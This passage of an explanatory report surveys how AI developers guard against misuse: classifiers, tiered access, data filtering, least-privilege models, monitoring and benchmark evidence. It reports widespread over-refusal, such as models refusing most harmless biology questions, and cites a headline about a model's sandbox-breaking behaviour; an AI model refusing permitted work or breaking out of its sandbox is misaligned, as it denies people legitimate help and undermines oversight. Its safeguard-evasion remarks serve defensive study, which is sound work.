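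Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plan for using classifiers against CBRN misuse. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and updates a score with each token (a word or part of a word), so the system can step in before the answer is complete. In slower checks afterward, a model that uses little compute might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When staff or outside testers find a way past the safeguards, Anthropic retrains the classifiers on what they found.

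This cycle makes the classifier better at recognising one kind of content. A biology classifier should give a low score to a request for a system to track dissidents, because the request has nothing to do with biology. Lowering the blocking threshold would stop more biology questions but still miss nearly all the surveillance requests.

Training a model to refuse requests in one domain can also make it refuse unrelated harmful requests, because the same model answers questions on every subject. This happened when Qwen3-8B was trained to refuse manipulative political requests. A separate classifier can't have this effect because it doesn't change the model's own behaviour.

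Protection can be uneven even within a domain. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as blocking "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". The toxin researchers described in Anthropic's later threat report could do most of their work because it fell outside that class.

Some parts of the system serve every domain. Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse across all its models, and a company that has built one classifier can reuse much of the engineering for another. It would still need suitable examples, a tolerable rate of false alarms, and specialists to define the new category. Meeting those needs is probably harder than building the software.

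Safeguards for one domain can cause false alarms in others. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra, which look for both cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, might interrupt tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### One model with two levels of protection

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos through either a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme.

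When Fable's safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications send it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who build their own software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. The two domains also have separate routes to fuller access, so Anthropic can change how it handles one without changing the other.

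The published test scores only partly show how much the safeguards withhold. On a test of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely affected general scientific work. In the protected domains, the page gives scores only for Mythos: 76.3% on a test of cybersecurity scenarios, 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws and 85.1% on a protein design task. Without Fable's scores on the same tests, outsiders can't calculate how much of this ability ordinary users lose.

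Anthropic chose how much protection to apply in each product and to whom, so a refusal rate for biology or cybersecurity applies only to a particular product and type of customer. A single figure for "Claude 5.2" would mean little. Anthropic doesn't describe any difference between the two products in domains such as fraud or surveillance, and users of both presumably get similar refusals there.

A developer can also change the strength of a safeguard after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

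Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as those of the previous model. That is possible if nearly all the blocks Anthropic removed were false alarms. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 990 are harmless. The developer could stop blocking 850 of the harmless requests and still block all ten dangerous ones. It could also remove 850 blocks and let several dangerous requests through. The percentage reduction would be the same in both cases, so only a test on harmful requests can distinguish them.

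OpenAI has made a similar choice for cybersecurity. It gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then expand access for people defending computer systems.

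### The case for guarding the gravest harms first

The main argument for starting with biology is severity. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, whereas most weapons have local effects. Anthropic adds that the materials for biological work are becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. If materials are less of an obstacle to an attacker, lack of knowledge becomes a more important one, and a model can supply the missing knowledge.

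In a test by Anthropic, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude 4 models much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

Someone with a written plan still has much to do before they have a weapon. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and found no sign that its model helped. The much larger Active Site trial also found no significant uplift on its main measure. Anthropic describes a biological attack with AI help as unlikely but potentially very damaging, and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

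Developers also concentrate on a few domains because specialists are scarce. Experts in the field have to write OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages of creating a threat. The company may also commission laboratory studies and outside evaluations, which take a lot of time and money. Doing the same for dozens of domains would leave few qualified people for each.

Adding classifiers would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company ran 20 classifiers on every request, and each wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless requests. If their errors were independent, together they would block 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless requests. Real errors would be concentrated in subjects close to each forbidden category, so the model would become useless to some users while others hardly noticed. Biology researchers already have this problem when models refuse harmless protein-design work.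 In domains such as surveillance or labour management, where much of the demand is lawful, a strict classifier would probably block even more legitimate work for each harmful request it stopped.

A narrow focus also has a practical justification. Refusing to help with an ordinary fraud may prevent little because the person planning it can manage without a model, while a beginner trying to make a biological weapon may depend much more on expert help. OpenAI's "net new" criterion follows this reasoning, which favours domains where a lack of knowledge stops people.

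### Are common harms neglected?

Tech Against Terrorism objects that this approach protects people from unlikely disasters while neglecting harms that already occur. It argues that governments and developers treat terrorism as part of cybersecurity or CBRN risk, although terrorists spend most of their time on other activities. One of these is operational security, which models usually helped with in the organisation's pilot. The organisation also wants more attention to fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. It says a few funders concerned with human extinction and other catastrophes dominate philanthropic spending on AI safety, and that specialists in terrorism and similar harms have little contact with the field.

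It supports this with records of more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, which are linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths are much firmer evidence than a hypothetical pandemic. But a link to an attack doesn't show that the attack would have failed without the model. Tech Against Terrorism largely agrees with sceptics that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do.

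Whether the gravest harms deserve priority depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If AI created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would be ten. Tech Against Terrorism calls extinction scenarios very improbable but offers no estimate. Even if extinction is very improbable, preventing biological attacks might still deserve priority, because an attack could kill millions without threatening humanity as a whole.

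The organisation also disputes the claim that models add little to what people can already find. It compared the models' answers with equivalent web searches, and 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information. This is good evidence that refusals can matter, but it mostly concerns the kinds of weapon that the frameworks already prioritise. It doesn't show that models offer a similar advantage in the everyday activities that Tech Against Terrorism considers neglected.

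The evidence is mixed on whether work on catastrophic risks takes protection away from common harms. The companies most committed to that work can evidently guard against ordinary violence too, but they don't always do so. Claude was among the safest models in the terrorism pilot and refused most often in the CCDH test of violent scenarios, although Anthropic's framework has no threshold for either subject. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that usually helped in the CCDH test, months after OpenAI had started applying its High safeguards in biology.

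OpenAI's more recent *Safety overview* (2026) also suggests that the two aims are compatible. It reports that Astra handles requests for help with fraud and planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor, even though cybersecurity was the main concern at launch. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. It gives no figures for fraud or violence, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

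Many of the worst results in the terrorism pilot had little to do with how OpenAI or Anthropic rank harms. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and most came from other developers. The models refused only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons, even though chemical weapons are among the highest priorities in all the frameworks described here. Stricter rules for common harms at two or three leading companies would not improve models whose developers guard even the most serious domains poorly.

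Tech Against Terrorism's argument about measurement is stronger. Developers publish detailed thresholds and test results for biology and cybersecurity, but outsiders have to run their own tests to learn how often models help with ordinary terrorism, surveillance or environmental crime. Such tests don't need a laboratory or a new classifier. Tech Against Terrorism funded its own pilot, and Bugaud worked alone. A shortage of experts may explain why companies don't build a classifier for every harm, but it is a poor reason not to publish refusal rates by domain.

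## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Refusal rates for each domain would show developers where their safeguards are weak. To strengthen those domains, they can train a model on more kinds of harmful requests, keep hazardous knowledge out of it, restrict who can use its riskier abilities, or watch for misuse over time. Any of these can make the model less useful to people doing legitimate work.

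### Broader safety training

If models refuse poorly where they have had few safety examples, the obvious remedy is to write more. In *SafeSci*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in seven scientific fields. They built a benchmark of 250,000 questions and a separate training set of 1.5 million examples.

The researchers wrote more than 90% of the benchmark questions by filling templates with facts from scientific databases. Some questions test safety knowledge that a model should share, and others pose safety risks, so the model should refuse to answer them. The conference summary of *SafeSci* gives first aid for a chemical spill as an example of knowledge and instructions for making a toxin as an example of risk. A model earns credit on risky questions only by refusing, so Li and colleagues' objection to accuracy scores applies only to the knowledge questions.

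Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models on five random samples of 3,000 questions. On average, the models refused 56% of risky questions in materials science and 51% in biology, but 18% in engineering and 12% in psychology. Individual models had wider gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 95% of risky questions in materials science and 13% in psychology. No model refused more than 23% of risky psychology questions.

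The models also refused between 5% and 43% of harmless questions. Over-refusal was worst in biology, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 93% of harmless questions and Grok 4.1 refused 89% with its reasoning mode on. In medicine, the same two models refused 8% and 19%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate virus names and kinds of toxin with refusal.

The researchers then trained three small open-weight models on the new examples. The table shows two of them before and after training.

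| Field | Qwen3-8B: risky questions refused | Qwen3-8B: knowledge questions correct | Llama 3.1 8B: risky questions refused | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 41% → 95% | 56% → 42% | 55% → 86% | 75% → 42% |
| Chemistry | 37% → 83% | 52% → 77% | 49% → 94% | 46% → 79% |
| Medicine | 21% → 94% | 56% → 84% | 69% → 97% | 57% → 81% |
| Materials science | 52% → 85% | 68% → 77% | 87% → 99% | 66% → 72% |
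| Physics | 23% → 28% | 67% → 53% | 33% → 29% | 56% → 56% |
| Engineering | 16% → 19% | 68% → 63% | 27% → 32% | 53% → 53% |
| Psychology | 14% → 8% | 68% → 69% | 20% → 21% | 62% → 68% |

The training made both models much safer overall, but their safety became less even across fields. The difference between Qwen3-8B's best and worst fields grew from 38 percentage points to 87, and Llama's grew from 67 to 78. The third model, Qwen3-14B, followed the same pattern, except that it also improved considerably in physics.

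This is likely because the researchers built the training set the same way as the benchmark, largely from databases of chemicals, proteins, drugs and materials. They found little existing safety data in physics or psychology. More examples will therefore narrow the gap only if they come from the neglected domains.

In biology, all three models refused far more risky questions after training but answered fewer harmless ones correctly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models over-refused because the training didn't teach them to distinguish knowledge from risk. They didn't publish over-refusal rates for the trained models, so some of the drop may come from wrong answers rather than refusals. In chemistry and medicine, both measures improved. Those gains may be smaller on requests with unfamiliar wording, because the training and test questions have similar templates.

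Writing good examples is also difficult. The scientists whom Zhu and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about which questions were dangerous.

### Keeping hazardous material out of pretraining

Data filtering removes hazardous text before training, so it limits what a model can do rather than which requests it answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then selected which of them to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of all pretraining documents.

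The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. On one version of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. They could still use hazardous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool.

Filtering also seems to suit some domains much better than others. Other researchers had poor results when they filtered out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies. If so, it would do little to prevent surveillance or labour exploitation, where misuse mostly takes ordinary skill in planning, writing and software. It would mainly strengthen protection in the scientific domains that leading developers already guard most heavily.

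Filtering a dangerous subject out of training data also weakens a model's ability in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this effect by removing medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. In their largest model, token filtering reduced medical ability to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

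They also tested the common worry that a filtered model won't understand a dangerous subject well enough to know when to refuse. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives clearer figures for the damage to biology. It reports loss, which rises as a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In a model with about a billion parameters, removing medical documents raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions (about a third as much) and 0.03 on general ones.

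Glarou and Jaggi then added training steps that suppressed medical knowledge. The loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions and by only 0.59, about a seventh as much, on biology questions. The method is promising, but we can't tell from a model this small how much capability a leading model would lose through filtering.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Their predictions worsened most for viruses that infect people, and most of that decline was in one family, the retroviruses. Filtering would therefore most hinder scientists who develop treatments for retroviruses.

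### Giving users only the capabilities they need

Filtering denies knowledge to everyone, including specialists with good reasons to want it. Developers could instead train one model and limit how much of it each user can reach. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, call this a least-privilege language model, after the computer security rule that users should have only the access their task requires.

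In their design, a monitor gathers information about the request, a decision rule sets a privilege level, and the system restricts the model's internal calculations to match. A model's calculations use large grids of numbers. The researchers approximate a grid, *W*, as a sum of simpler pieces and choose how many to include:

*W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g*

Each product is one piece, and *g* is the privilege level. Lowering *g* leaves the model with fewer calculations to use, and raising it restores them.

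In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, Rauba and colleagues found settings that lowered test scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. But the settings suppressed whole subjects rather than only their dangerous parts, so a student would also lose help with chemistry homework. Rauba and colleagues warn that users might recover the suppressed abilities, and that a company could use the same method for hidden censorship or discriminatory tiers of access.

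*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes adding removable modules during pretraining, each specialising in a subject such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Removing a module leaves a model much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out, so a developer could serve both trusted and ordinary users after a single training run. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more ability in the removed subjects, while ability in other subjects changed little.

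O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a filtered model can consult a database of dual-use material only for trusted users.

All these designs need some way to decide whom to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet applicants for their least restricted models, though for whole products rather than parts of a model. The benefit to legitimate specialists could be large. Suppose a public model refuses 60% of harmless protein-design requests, and the researchers who make 70% of those requests get verified access to a version that refuses 5%. The overall refusal rate falls to 21.5%. But everyone else, likely including students, independent scientists and people at small institutions, still faces a 60% refusal rate.

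Verification can confirm where someone works but not what they intend. Checking qualifications alone wouldn't have stopped the working scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases, but checking their institutions and funders might have caught some of them.

Verified access also suits only some domains. Biologists and security researchers usually have employers or publications that a developer can check. There is no comparable credential for managing staff or writing about politics, so the method does little to help with labour exploitation or election interference.

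### Watching for misuse over time

A closed service's developer can add safeguards after release because every request passes through its servers. Only a service can provide the safeguard of monitoring across conversations and accounts. Anyone with an open-weight model's file can remove its safeguards, and Maiwald and colleagues found that further training can undo even data filtering.

Monitoring a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. In GAO's covert tests, a system that examined the whole series would have had a better chance of recognising the attack plan than one that judged each answer separately. Monitoring also doesn't depend on a request mentioning a forbidden subject, so it could help in domains such as fraud and surveillance, where individual requests often look like ordinary work.

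Anthropic's bans in its five biological cases and OpenAI's suspensions of users who asked about poisons and biological weapons are some evidence that monitoring works, although some of those users had already received substantial help. Such cases can't show what share of misuse gets caught, because they include only the misuse that monitoring detected.

False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each request in a harmful project, it will flag at least one of 15 requests about 96% of the time. If it has a 2% chance of flagging each harmless request, a scientist who makes 200 of them has a 98% chance of at least one flag. (Both figures assume the flags are independent.) A developer therefore can't ban people after one flag and has to look for patterns, which means examining more of their conversations. Users lose some privacy, and a mistaken ban harms them far more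 than a mistaken refusal.

### Better measurement

These remedies are hard to judge without tests that show both what a safeguard stops and its drawbacks. Four practices would help: reporting results by domain, including harmless requests that match the dangerous ones, having specialists check the answers, and comparing the answers with what people can find through a search engine. The table shows how far some of the main studies have adopted these practices.

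| Study | Results by domain | Matching harmless requests | Specialists check answers | Comparison with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | Yes, seven domains | Partly: requests to analyse the same harm | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, seven sciences | Partly: same fields, but no exact pairs | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes, using the same terms | Yes, on a sample | Yes |
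| Weidener and colleagues | One domain only | Yes, in sets of three | No | No |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Yes, by kind of misuse | Partly: different stated purposes | Its own grading | Yes |
| GAO | Two scenarios | No | Yes | No |

No study in the table fully adopts all four. The two experiments with novices and Anthropic's expert-graded test of weapon planning measured uplift directly, which goes further than a web search comparison.

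The amount of work required explains some of the gaps. Having three people check one model's answers to all 3,000 SciHazard questions would take about 13,500 hours of work at the pace of Li and colleagues' specialists, so most studies will have to rely on samples. Reporting results by domain takes almost no extra work once the test is finished. Li and colleagues have questions in 12 disciplines and could presumably break down their existing results by discipline.

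### Must stricter safeguards refuse more harmless requests?

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, suggests that models don't have to over-refuse to be safe. The audit covers more than 7 million responses, and the correlation between a model's over-refusal and its harmful compliance was close to zero (−0.03). In one of its tests, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful help with 0.16% of dangerous ones. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and gave harmful help with 11.7% of the dangerous ones.

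This result is uncertain because, with only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Disagreement between the audit's two graders about harmful compliance could also hide a real relationship. A separate test of 32 models, mentioned earlier, found that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

The audit also compares different developers' models on general tests and tests about demographic groups. One developer may have trained its model better than another, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer tightened one model's safeguards in one domain.

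In the SafeSci results, Gemini 3 Pro refused nearly the same share of risky questions in chemistry (92%) and biology (93%), but it refused 15% of harmless questions in chemistry and 45% in biology. How many harmless questions a strict model refuses evidently depends on how well it can tell them apart from harmful ones in that subject.

Biology looks like a hard case in these results. Six models refused at least three-quarters of risky biology questions, but none of them answered more than 57% of the biology knowledge questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered 75% of the knowledge questions correctly but refused only 55% of the risky ones.

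The recorded refusals may understate how often models withhold answers to harmless questions. By the researchers' count, GPT-5.2 refused 13% of harmless biology questions, yet it got only 26% of the biology knowledge questions right, compared with 81% in medicine. It seems unlikely that a model this capable knew so little biology, so the count may have missed some refusals or blocked answers.

Even in biology, though, a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well when the danger is visible, as Grok 4.20 did in the protein-design tests. A developer can make a model stricter by lowering the level of suspicion at which it refuses, but it will then refuse more requests of both kinds. The developer can also improve the model's ability to tell them apart, which raises Youden's J (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) and can reduce both harmful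 answers and needless refusals.

A scientist designing an antidote and one designing a poison may make identical requests. A developer can then tell them apart only with information from outside the request, such as who is asking or what they have asked before.
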